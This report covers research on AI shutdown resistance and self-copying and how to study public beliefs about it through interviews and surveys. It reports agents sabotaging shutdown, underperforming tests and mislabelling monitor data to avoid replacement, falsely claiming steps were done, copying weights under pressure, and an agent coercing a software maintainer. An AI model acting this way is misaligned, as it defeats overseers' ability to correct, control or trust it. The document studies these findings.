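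| Model | Success when the model did not refuse | Success counting refusals as failures | Weights copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% | Another model's |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% | Another model's |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% | Another model's |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% | Another model's |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% | Its own |

The last column is important for the answer key because only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models showed skill at the task, but they couldn't reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead.

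In one run, Qwen3.6-27B produced a chain of three copies, each on a new machine, with no human help after the first prompt. But the researchers had told it to do this, named the target, and made each target easy to break into. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside a laboratory to be finding reachable machines with suitable chips.

Whether a system would *try* to copy itself without an instruction is a separate question, and the results look contradictory. The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which more than half of the models tested attempted it under operational pressure. They also cite an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model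 then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents.

The findings are compatible because the positive ones come from tests that gave the AI a reason to make copies. Sometimes that reason is close to an instruction. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent must keep a service balanced across machines while an automatic process keeps cutting back what the agent has deployed. An agent that makes extra copies in this test may only be carrying out its assigned task.

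### In ordinary use

None of these studies documents an agent avoiding shutdown or copying itself in ordinary use. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Anthropic's 2025 study, describes new cases of agents sabotaging work and mislabelling data, but states that these are "not real-world incidents". The researchers deliberately searched for failures, so the rates they found are weak evidence of how often such failures would happen by chance.

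They do recount one incident outside the laboratory in which an autonomous agent tried to coerce a person. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected the agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack to pressure him into changing his mind. But the agent was trying to get its code accepted, and nobody was trying to switch it off.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on how well they support claims about dangerous behaviour. No study scored high on external validity, which is how far its results can be expected to hold in real deployment. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible" and called autonomous replication "speculative" because the two available studies had opposite results. These labels describe the strength of the evidence,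 not the probability of the behaviour. The review covers only systems up to mid-2025, so it excludes the models that did best in Palisade's copying test.

The lack of recorded incidents is reassuring only to the extent that someone would notice one. In 35% of the self-preservation cases in SurvAIval, the agent promised to take the needed step and never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step that it had not. The agent would have seemed cooperative to a user who read only the conversation. Small failures of this kind could therefore happen at work today without anyone recording them as self-preservation. Self-copying should be easier to spot because it involves moving very large files and running expensive chips, although Air and colleagues point out that AI companies do both routinely.

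### A drive, a by-product or an artefact

People who accept all these numbers still disagree about how to interpret them. Some see a drive, a general tendency of the system to keep itself running whatever its task. Others see only a by-product of the system trying to finish its task, or an artefact of a test that resembled a puzzle or a story.

Palisade's maths test fits the by-product reading well. The models had a task, the shutdown interrupted it, and clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. An easy maths quiz with a sudden shutdown notice also looks rather like a puzzle whose real challenge is the notice. A little evidence points the other way. Zhang and colleagues note that in Palisade's tests, telling a model it would never run again modestly raised sabotage among models that already resisted. In the follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, however, models with clear instructions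 complied even when told they would be permanently replaced.

SurvAIval gives better evidence, because Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs of scenarios that ask for the same decision but change who stands to lose from it. Some pairs suggest that agents resist because of the task or other people. Agents asked to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10% of conversations, but in 54% when that memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. When a cost cut would remove the agent, self-preservation appeared in 51% of conversations. When the same cut would remove an ordinary tool, agents resisted in 64%, and none of them mentioned their own fate.

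Other pairs are harder to explain that way because the agent had no unfinished job to protect. Agents gave deliberately wrong answers on a short knowledge test in 24% of conversations when a high score would lead to them being replaced and deleted, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence. Agents labelling transcripts to train a lie detector also mislabelled deceptive transcripts more often when the detector would monitor the agents themselves (21%) than when it would monitor another agent or a human employee (7%).

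The reasons that agents gave shifted in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, self-preservation in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% of all conversations to 3%, while self-preservation in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved task-related self-preservation and left the other kind unchanged. A stated reason may not be the real cause, but the two kinds responded to different changes, so both "it wants to finish the job" and "it acts to protect itself" describe some of the behaviour.

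The agents may simply have been playing along with a test. Opus 4's blackmail rates suggest that its behaviour depends on whether it believes the situation is real, but the comparison sorts runs by the model's own remarks about this, and whatever prompted those remarks may also have affected the blackmail. When Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were in an evaluation, self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. Two of the three models whose reasoning they could read identified almost every conversation as a test and still showed self-preservation. These results are evidence against the idea that the behaviour depends on the model believing the situation is real, but they don't rule out role-play, since a model that recognises a test may still act out the part the test seems to call for.

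Kutasov and colleagues provide some support for the dotted arrow from fiction. They suspect that, because Claude 4 models' safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, the models treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations from their training text about what an AI would do next. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and fictional stories of AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. This makes the fiction explanation more credible, but good examples might also correct a fault with another cause.

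The peer-preservation results are hard to classify. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting peers, so the behaviour was not part of the assigned task. According to a second Fortune article, the researchers suggest that models may have picked up a human habit of protecting others or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, neither of which is a desire to keep themselves running.

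More tests that change one thing at a time would help. Moving the shutdown to after the record-sorting agent has finished should eliminate resistance that is only a by-product of doing the task, but not resistance that comes from a drive to survive. If the agent also protects a plain backup program from the same shutdown, self-interest is a poor explanation. Reversing the consequences can separate motive from carelessness. Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 label ten refusals by another model, and warned it that accurate labels would lead to training the refusals away. It mislabelled all ten. When they reversed what the labels would lead to, the errors disappeared, which carelessness alone can't explain.

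Even perfect tests would not resolve all of the disagreement. People who accept instrumental convergence already expected self-preservation as a by-product of pursuing other goals, and they doubt that operators can foresee every instruction an agent will need. Sceptics reply that if one clear instruction stops the behaviour, the operator still controls what the agent pursues. The tests also don't measure whether a system feels anything.

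### The answer key on 5 December 2026

None of the claims below qualifies for the mark "shown in use". AI systems have acted to avoid being shut down in tests, so when an interviewee says that AI can already do this, a researcher should ask where they think it has happened before marking the answer. The answer key will also need regular revision because test results can change quickly. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of copying attempts in Palisade's tests, while Opus 4.6, released less than a year later, succeeded in 81%.

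| Claim | Mark | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Some AI agents act to avoid shutdown or replacement | Shown in tests | Several independent studies, with rates that vary widely by model |
| Most AI agents resist whenever someone tries to switch them off | Not shown | Clear instructions often remove the resistance, and some recent models rarely show it |
| AI agents can carry out separate steps of self-copying | Shown in tests | Government evaluations in a sealed-off environment |
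| An AI agent can copy itself to another machine on request | Shown in tests | Models with downloadable weights, on deliberately weak targets |
| A leading company's model can take its own weights from the company's servers and run them elsewhere | Not shown | In the full copying test, these models installed another model's weights |
| AI agents try to copy themselves without an instruction to do so | Shown in tests | Only where the test supplied a threat or other pressure |
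| An AI agent has avoided shutdown in ordinary use | Not shown | No documented case in these studies, though mild cases would be easy to miss |
| An AI agent has copied itself in ordinary use | Not shown | No documented case in these studies |
| A general drive to survive causes the behaviour seen in tests | Disputed | Some results follow the agent's own fate, others the task or the people who depend on it |

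## Interviewing the public without suggesting the answer

An interviewer who opens by asking whether an AI system would resist being switched off cannot tell whether the person had already thought of that possibility. In *Mental Models Interviews*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) recommend letting people say as much as possible about how they see a risk while introducing as few outside ideas and terms as possible. But they also want the expert diagram mostly finished beforehand, because it determines which topics the interview has to cover. The interviewer therefore needs to know the diagram well but avoid revealing its contents for most of the conversation.

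### The order of the questions

The interview starts wide and narrows. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, recommend an open question, then prompts such as "can you tell me more about that?", and more directive questions only when the person has run out of things to say. No study has published such a protocol for AI self-preservation, but one could run like this:

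1. "Tell me about AI."
2. Follow-ups on whatever the person raised, in the person's own words: "You said it learns. Can you tell me more about that?"
3. Broad questions based on the diagram: "How does it come to do the things it does?" "Does it ever do things its makers didn't intend?"
4. Shutdown: "Suppose an AI program is halfway through a job and somebody goes to switch it off. What happens?" Then, "Why?"
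5. Goals: "People sometimes talk about an AI having goals. What does that mean to you, if anything?"
6. Copying: "Could an AI program end up running on a different computer? How would that come about?"

The wording of the shutdown question matters a lot. "What happens?" allows people to answer that the program simply turns off. "What would it do?" implies that it would do something, and "Would it try to save itself?" also suggests a motive. If the interviewer mentions a robot uprising, even as a joke, everything the person says afterwards about machines and control is hard to use.

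The transcript should show at which step each idea came up. Someone who says at the start, without being asked, that AI "won't let you turn it off" probably believed it before the interview, while someone who says it only after the shutdown question may have just thought of it. Both answers are useful, but only the first shows what comes to mind when somebody mentions AI.

Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom give two examples of misconceptions that an early direct question would have hidden. In interviews from the early 1990s that began with "tell us about climate change", people brought up the ozone hole, spray cans and carbon dioxide, but rarely energy use. The researchers learned that people had confused ozone depletion with global warming. If they had asked about energy use first, many people would presumably have agreed that it mattered, and the researchers would not have learned that few thought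 of it themselves. Later interviews about smart meters, which let utilities charge more for electricity at peak hours, began with "What have you heard about smart meters?" People liked the meters, partly because they expected advice on which appliances were using too much power. A more specific question would have revealed what the meters were for and corrected this mistake before the interviewers could record it.

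An open question can still contain an assumption. *Investing in a good pair of wellies*, a study of how non-experts understand climate terms, used the opening question "Which three climate change impacts are you most worried about?" This wording works if the aim is to learn what words people use for impacts. An equivalent question about AI would presuppose that the person is worried.

Interviewers also have to avoid teaching the people they interview. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise them to keep an encouraging, non-judgmental tone, let people search for a word, and wait until the end to give any information. The researchers find that subject experts struggle most to hold back from teaching, so an AI safety researcher may be a poor choice of interviewer. They also advise against using focus groups to study what individuals understand, because people in groups tend to hold back beliefs that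 the others don't share. Someone who suspects that a chatbot has feelings would probably keep quiet if everyone else were laughing at the idea.

### How many people to interview

Interviews are slow to hold and slower to analyse, so researchers usually stop when new people stop adding new beliefs. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom say that 10 to 15 interviews are often enough to catch the most common ones. If a share $p$ of the population would mention a belief, the chance that at least one of $n$ interviewees mentions it is

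$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

*Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an idea that one person in five would report. With 14 interviews, there is a 95% chance that at least one person will mention it. If only one person in fifty would report the idea, that chance falls to about 25%, and reaching 95% would take roughly 150 interviews.

Finding a belief in interviews is much easier than measuring how common it is. If 5 out of 25 interviewees say that an AI system would resist shutdown to finish its job, that is 20% of the sample, but the share in the population could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. That range assumes that the interviewees are a random sample, which they almost never are. The other 20 may reject the idea, or it may not have occurred to them. *Confirmatory Questionnaires*, the next chapter of the book by Morgan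 and colleagues, suggests that a hundred or more interviews would give fairly accurate estimates, but few projects have the resources for that many.

Asking each person for more answers also helps. Weller and colleagues analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of in a category, such as fruits or scary things. Ten people's full lists captured 95% of the most prominent items, but only 53% when the analysis kept three answers per person. Causal beliefs are more complicated than lists of fruit, so these percentages won't carry over exactly. Still, asking "anything else?" takes little time and may bring out a second or third explanation for why an AI system would resist being switched off.

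### Coding answers against the expert model

Once the interviews are typed up, two people independently mark which parts of the expert model each interviewee mentioned. They add new codes for anything the experts left out. Subject experts also read the interviews to pick out possible misunderstandings. The three invented answers below show how this would work with the draft diagram of shutdown resistance.

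| Invented answer | How it compares with the expert model | What the coder records |
|---|---|---|
| "If it's in the middle of something it'll try and stop you, because it can't finish if it's off." | Matches the arrow from "shutdown stands in the way of the task" to an attempt to avoid shutdown | Link present, marked as disputed among experts |
| "It's got no feelings, so it'd never do anything to stop you." | Contradicts the widely accepted point that a system can block a shutdown without feeling anything | Misunderstanding about what an attempt requires |
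| "They'd never turn it off anyway. The whole hospital runs on it." | Has no counterpart | New factor: people depend on the system too much to switch it off |

Many experts would agree with the first half of the second answer. The mistake is inferring the second half from the first. A coder who marked the whole answer wrong would record an error about sentience that the person may not have made.

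The third answer should go back to the experts. The draft diagram covers whether a system can resist shutdown and whether safeguards hold, but not whether anybody would be willing to switch it off. A system that a hospital relies on could stay running for years without resisting shutdown. If the experts accept this, the researchers add the factor and draw an arrow from it to "the system stays on".

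Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom call 70% agreement between two coders relatively good for a complex coding scheme, and note that researchers usually correct the figure for chance. The correction matters most for rare codes. If two coders each applied a code to a random tenth of the answers, they would agree on 82% of them, nearly always because neither had applied it.

"It wants to finish the job" and "it carries on because that's how they programmed it" are easy to confuse in a transcript. It would be better to have the interviewer ask another question than to merge the two codes, as coders usually do when they can't tell codes apart, because the difference between these answers is much of what the study is meant to measure.

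People use "want" figuratively when they say that a laptop "wants" to restart. A participant who says that an AI "wants to stay on" may be speaking figuratively or literally, and it is often impossible to tell which from the transcript alone. The interviewer has to ask at the time, "You said it wants to stay on. What do you mean by 'wants'?" Otherwise, a coder may read a figure of speech as a belief that AI has a wish to live, and the study may end up reporting a difference between the public and experts that comes only from everyday phrasing.

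A strict rule for coding answers is safer when no interviewer could ask people what they meant. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* coded written comments only for what they explicitly stated. A comment that AI was nothing to worry about did not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction, even though the writer may well have believed it could not. The rule misses unstated beliefs, but it stops coders from adding their own guesses about what people believe.

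The polling company YouGov took a looser approach. In April 2026 it had an AI system interview 1,184 US adults about AI, and used AI to sort their answers into 13 themes. One of these, "long term existential risk", came up in 20% of the interviews. The theme covers AI escaping human control, but also AI as a weapon and changes in who holds power. To illustrate it, YouGov quotes a man who expects AI to affect society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined. His remark does not mention extinction, loss of control or even harm. I can't tell from one quotation how well the software sorted the other answers, but I would not read the 20% as the share of people who fear that AI will escape human control.

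### What people bring up on their own

No published interview study or citizens' panel seems to cover shutdown, AI goals or self-copying. The evidence therefore has to come from open questions about AI in general, which can at least show what ideas people start with.

Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, asked 330 Americans, "How would you describe Artificial Intelligence to a friend?" Software grouped the answers by similarity of wording. The largest group (132 people) described a system that finds patterns and makes predictions, and another 41 described an assistant that saves time. A further 81 described something that imitates human behaviour, such as conversation or emotional support. The researchers call the remaining group of 76 "disruptive agent", which refers to AI changing jobs and social norms, not to a system with goals. They used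 the most frequent adjectives, nouns and verbs to reconstruct a typical definition, "AI is a human-like computer capable of learning".

Someone who starts by thinking of AI as "human-like" might work out what happens at shutdown by imagining what a person would do, while someone who starts from "makes predictions" might find the question odd. This is a guess, since Moreira and colleagues didn't ask about it, but steps 2 and 4 of the protocol could test it.

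The kind of AI people have in mind also matters. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) reports two national US surveys of how laypeople define AI. Workers asked about AI in the workplace emphasised efficiency and automation, while the general public, asked about daily life, linked AI to a wide range of everyday technologies. An interviewee picturing a voice assistant may correctly say that you can just unplug it, but that answer may not apply to other AI systems.

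Moreira and colleagues also asked people to write down their fears and hopes. Lost jobs were by far the most common theme, with 144 mentions, and none of the five largest themes was about AI acting on its own. Fewer people mentioned this. "AI becoming uncontrollable" came up 15 times among the most fearful white participants, and "AI gaining consciousness" came up 10 times among political independents with average levels of hope. Moreira and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that the public fears AI getting out of control. In a later task, participants chose between fears and hopes taken from interviews with prominent people in AI. A fear that someone picks from a list may be sincere, but it is weak evidence that the person would have brought it up unprompted.

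The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of this risk, asks a narrower question. It has people list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, from most to least probable, and counts how many people include AI. It accepts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". In samples of 300 US adults, the share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the fourth survey.

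With 300 people in each survey, a rise from 15% to 24% is larger than chance would usually produce. But the post reporting the 24% says that the number isn't very meaningful by itself, because some participants gave careless or inconsistent answers. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but ranks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic above it counts as unaware. Someone who writes "AI" may be thinking of a system that refuses to be switched off, or of a government that lets software launch missiles. In a mental-models study, the interviewer's obvious next question is "How would that happen?"

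Interviews allow that question, but the published ones have mostly used it on other subjects. The interviews in *Reflection of Its Creators* began well, with "When you hear Artificial Intelligence, or AI, what do you think of?" The interviewers then covered current uses, trust, the future and concerns, but had no set question about shutdown, goals or copying. According to the summary in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, both the 25 members of the public and the 20 experts stressed that AI systems reflect the values and biases of the people who make them. Human oversight had wide support, especially in high-stakes areas such as health care. These results fit the part of the expert model in which developers' choices shape what a system does. They don't show what either group thinks about behaviour that developers didn't choose, which is what experts mostly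 argue about.

The FrameWorks Institute (2021), which studies how to communicate about social issues, came closer to the mental-models design. It interviewed 25 people across the US over Zoom in October 2020 to uncover their unstated assumptions about AI. It also interviewed 11 researchers and advocates as its experts, but concentrated on policing, child welfare and health care. The public interviews also took place two years before ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

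### Reasons for seeing no threat

The most detailed written explanations come from people who were unconvinced. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why, then coded the comments of the 342 who disagreed. A comment could receive several codes.

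| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough to do harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of these people were objecting to the comparison with nuclear war, which the statement itself introduced. Far fewer gave reasons that bear on self-preservation. About 30 wrote that AI would stay under control, and about 17 wrote that it wasn't capable of harm.

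"Control" also covers several beliefs. One person wrote that AI "will only do as programed". Another couldn't see why the computer running a dangerous AI "cannot just be shut off". Others expected regulation to keep it safe. In the expert diagram, the first belief is about how training produces behaviour and the second is about whether safeguards work, so a mental-models study would need to code them separately.

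Rethink Priorities suggests that many of the control comments rest on factual confusion. That is fair for "only as programed", at least for language models, since engineers don't write their behaviour line by line. It is too harsh for the shut-off comment, because AI experts disagree about whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 41% of experts less familiar with instrumental convergence also held the related view that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, as did 29% of those more familiar with the concept.

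People who commented on capability often made the same inference as in the second invented answer. One person thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over "because they don't experience actual emotion". Two others pointed out that AI has no body. These comments are useful to anyone writing an explanation because they show that it needs to cover how a system could act against a shutdown without emotions or a body.

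However, Rethink Priorities did not formally code the comments of people who agreed with the statement, and noted that many just repeated that AI was risky. People who expect AI to resist shutdown are probably more common in that group, so the study gives many reasons why AI would not be a threat and almost none why it would. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may have thought of their reasons after forming their opinions. An interviewer can't rule that out either, but can at least ask whether the person would change their view if the reason turned out to be wrong.

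### Who agrees to take part

Rethink Priorities, the Existential Risk Observatory, and Moreira and colleagues all recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Moreira and colleagues matched their sample to the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics, but people who do online studies may still differ from the public in how much they know or think about AI. The people whose comments Rethink Priorities coded had a median age of 30.

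Everyone in YouGov's sample had agreed to chat with an AI interviewer, so people who distrust AI too much to do that are probably missing, and they may have the most to say about control. YouGov states that the results are not nationally representative. The AI interviewer also tailored its follow-up questions to each person, so readers can't tell from the published quotations alone whether the person or the interviewer first raised the idea of AI escaping control.

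A small interview study needs varied participants so that it doesn't miss some beliefs entirely, but they don't have to mirror the population, because the study doesn't measure how common each belief is. Of the 25 members of the public interviewed for *Reflection of Its Creators*, none was 60 or older and 20 had at least a bachelor's degree. If retired people without degrees tend to think of AI as a robot, or as the voice on a scam call, those interviews were unlikely to reveal this. A study of AI self-preservation should include people who have never used a chatbot, people who refuse to, and people who supervise AI agents at work. The invitation should probably say that the interview is about technology, since one that mentions the dangers of AI will mostly attract people already thinking about them.

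## Surveying how common each belief is

Twenty-five interviews can give only a very rough estimate of how common a belief is. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people gives a more precise one. If 200 of them say that an AI system would resist shutdown to finish its job, the share in the population is probably between about 17.5% and 22.5%. But researchers can't ask a survey respondent "What do you mean by 'wants'?", so the designer has to learn from the interviews where people will misread a question and fix the wording before the survey goes out.

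### Turning interview answers into closed questions

A questionnaire about AI self-preservation needs questions about capability, cause and worry. Capability questions cover what AI systems can do now, and researchers can check the replies against an answer key. Cause questions cover why a system would try to preserve itself. Experts dispute many of these causes, so researchers can often only record which ones respondents accept. Worry questions measure how concerned respondents are and have no incorrect answers.

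A person's answer to one of these questions may not predict their answer to another. Someone may know that AI agents have resisted shutdown in tests, attribute it to unclear instructions, and not worry about it. Someone else may never have heard of the tests, imagine a robot that is afraid to die, and be very worried. A poll that measures only worry would record one concerned person and one unconcerned person, but not what either of them believes.

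The invented interview answers from the previous step could become closed questions like these:

| What the interviewee said | Closed question | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "If it's in the middle of something it'll try and stop you." | "In tests, have any AI programs acted to stop someone switching them off?" | Capability |
| The same answer | "Suppose an AI program has already finished its job when someone goes to switch it off. How likely is it to try to prevent this?" | Cause |
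| "It's got no feelings, so it'd never do anything to stop you." | "An AI program with no feelings could still act to stop someone switching it off. True or false?" | Cause |
| "They'd never turn it off anyway." | "If a hospital had a good reason to switch off an AI system it relied on, how likely is it that it would do so?" | Cause |
| No particular answer | "How worried are you, if at all, that AI programs will stop people switching them off?" | Worry |

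The capability question specifies whether it refers to tests or ordinary use because the answer key differs between the two. The item about feelings separates two beliefs that the interviewee treated as one.

The question about a finished job tests what respondents think causes AI to resist shutdown without suggesting a cause to them. Someone who thinks AI resists in order to finish its work should predict that it will now allow the shutdown. Asking "Does AI have a survival drive?" would be more direct, but many people who had never considered the matter would probably agree because it sounds plausible. Predicting that the AI will still resist doesn't establish that a respondent believes in a survival drive, since a system that imitates science fiction might also resist after finishing. The questionnaire should therefore go on to list possible reasons and ask respondents to rate how likely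 each one is, rather than pick one, because a person can believe that unfinished work and robot stories both contribute.

True-or-false items also need a "don't know" option, as in the radon test. The order of the questions matters too, because half a dozen questions about programs that block their own shutdown could make almost anyone more worried. To measure this effect, a designer can ask the worry question first for a random half of the sample and last for the other half, then compare their answers.

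### A knowledge test that includes shutdown

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the firm Bryson Gillette, comes closest to asking a national sample about AI capabilities related to shutdown. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through online panels between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and weighted the results to match the national population. It asked when AI would be able to do each of 16 things. Respondents could choose "already can", one of three future periods (the nearest was "within 2-3 years"), "never" or "not sure". Each respondent's knowledge score was the number of answers that matched the firm's key.

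Many people correctly judged that AI can already recommend films and products and translate correctly, and that it cannot experience genuine emotions or run a successful company. They did worse on misbehaviour, with just under half right about AI's ability to deceive humans and fewer right about its ability to act to prevent its own shutdown.

| | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
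| Correct answers out of 16 | 12–16 | 8–11 | 0–7 |
| Share of respondents | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Claim a basic understanding of AI | 45% | 42% | 35% |
| Claim a working knowledge of AI | 35% | 31% | 24% |

High scorers were older and better educated than low scorers. Among high scorers, 47% were 55 or over and 53% had been to college, whereas 22% of low scorers had. High scorers did not use AI noticeably more than other adults, although 29% of low scorers had never used it.

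A later test also found little connection between using AI and knowing about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026, who judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. They got 48% right on average, and people who use AI every day got 49%. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all respondents. Guessing at random between "accurate" and "inaccurate" would get about half right, so these scores are poor unless many people declined to guess. Either way, a survey about self-preservation should not treat people's own ratings of their AI knowledge as a measure of what they know.

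#### Who published the survey

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from advanced technology, presents the Bryson Gillette results as its own. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) uses them to argue for stronger oversight but does not state who paid for the work. The institute's interest in the results is a reason to look more closely at what the firm put in the test and how it worded the rest of the questionnaire, but not a reason to think that anyone miscounted.

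Before answering the questions on benefits and risks, respondents read a description of "Expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that can "independently pursue complex goals". Their answers therefore can't show how many people already thought of AI as having goals. The description of "Superhuman AI" added that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Both descriptions mentioned that the technology has supporters and critics.

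#### Whether the answer key holds up

The answer key counts "already can" as correct for resisting shutdown. That was defensible in October 2025, because Anthropic had published its blackmail tests earlier that year. But the question doesn't mention tests. A respondent who knew about them but thought behaviour in a contrived scenario didn't count might reasonably have chosen "within 2-3 years" and been marked wrong. The key would be right if the question specified "in tests". No documented case from ordinary use supported "already can" then or supports it now.

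"Deceive" is ambiguous in another way. Some people will take it to mean that an AI system's output can mislead someone, which is plainly true. Others will take it to mean that the system intends to mislead, and they may answer "never" because they doubt that software intends anything. That answer is wrong according to the key, even though many philosophers would sympathise with it.

Most specialists would probably agree with the answer key that today's AI systems have no genuine emotions, but no test can measure whether a system feels anything. Respondents therefore earn this point for sharing a common opinion rather than knowing a finding, and it would be safer to report the item separately. The item about running a successful company may soon become outdated, since its answer depends on what agents can do in a given year.

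The main problem for studying beliefs about self-preservation, though, is the total score. A person could get the deception and shutdown items wrong and the other 14 right, and still be well within the high group. Another could get both right by answering "already can" to everything, which earns a point for every ability AI does have. The total also counts "never", "not sure" and "within 2-3 years" as the same mistake when the correct answer is "already can". Someone planning an explanation would want to distinguish these answers, because the first shows firm disbelief, the second a gap in knowledge and the third a near miss.

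Results for pairs of items would be more useful than total scores. Among people who say that AI can already act against its own shutdown, those who also say it has genuine emotions probably have a different mental model of AI from those who say it has none. The firm collected the answers needed to compare these groups, but it published results by total score. Using the total to explain policy views is also a problem, because at least two of the 16 items are about AI behaving badly.

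### Seeking power, having motives and choosing goals

The Sentience Institute, a US research group that studies attitudes to animals and AI, came closer to asking about causes. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a one-off supplement to the institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey series, which began in 2021. The researchers surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023, asking to what extent current language models, "like ChatGPT", had each of 14 capacities. These included thinking analytically, being friendly with humans, having feelings, seeking power, having their own motivations and deciding their own goals.

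Pauketat and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, a method for finding out which answers rise and fall together from one respondent to the next. It models each person's rating of a capacity as a weighted sum of a few hidden scores, called factors, plus an error:

$$\text{rating} = \lambda_1 F_1 + \lambda_2 F_2 + \lambda_3 F_3 + e.$$

The weights $\lambda$ are the loadings. When all variables are standardized, a loading near 1 means that people who score high on the factor nearly always rate that capacity highly, and a loading near 0 means that the factor doesn't help predict the rating. If the factors are unrelated, the square of a loading is the share of the variation in ratings that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.86 corresponds to about 74%.

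Three factors fitted the ratings much better than one or two. The table below gives the loadings for half of the capacities.

| Capacity | Self-direction | Affective–experiential | Cognitive–relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 0.86 | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| Having their own motivations | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Deciding their own goals | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Self-awareness | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
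| Having feelings | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Experiencing emotions | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Maintaining human-safe goals | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

People who thought that ChatGPT sought power also tended to think that it had its own motives and chose its own goals. Feelings loaded mostly on a separate factor. This is some evidence that lay people can imagine a machine with goals but no emotions, although the small loadings of feelings and emotions on the self-direction factor suggest that people do not separate the two entirely.

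Loadings are calculated from correlations, so they don't measure how common a belief is. If every respondent had rated power-seeking 20 points lower, its loading would still be 0.86. A loading can be high even if hardly anyone believes that ChatGPT seeks power, as long as the few who do also believe that it has its own motives.

The three self-direction items also leave out the explanation that many safety researchers find most convincing, which is that an agent may resist shutdown in order to finish a task it was given. The record-sorting agent that disables its shutdown script, for example, got its goal from the company. A respondent who understood this might rate current models low on "deciding their own goals" and "having their own motivations" and still expect an agent to block a shutdown. Someone reading only the factor scores would wrongly conclude that this respondent sees AI as a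 passive tool.

Pauketat and colleagues also averaged all 14 ratings into a single score for mind perception, the extent to which people attribute thought, feeling or intention to something. People with higher scores tended to see AI as less threatening. Eight of the 14 capacities, including friendliness and upholding human values, load mainly on the cognitive–relational factor, so the average largely measures how well people think of chatbots. It doesn't show whether people who see chatbots as power-seeking feel more or less threatened. A separate score for self-direction would be a better test of that.

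Some of the supplement's other measures mix types of belief. One question asks whether respondents trust an AI's creators to be able to control "all current and future versions" of it. Someone who thinks companies control today's models but may lose control of later ones has to answer no, as does someone who thinks they have already lost control. The AI Risk score averages agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction with agreement that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world, so it combines a prediction with a judgement about priorities.

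However, the design has features worth copying. When the researchers asked which AI companies and products people had heard of, they included invented ones such as "Talos Systems" to catch respondents who claim to know every name. A questionnaire on self-preservation could include an invented incident for the same purpose. They also put the questions about science fiction near the end, after the questions about risk, so that a reminder of killer robots wouldn't influence the earlier answers.

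### Autonomous AI and human survival in the 2026 polls

Most polls measure only worry, and in September 2026 they found a lot of it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

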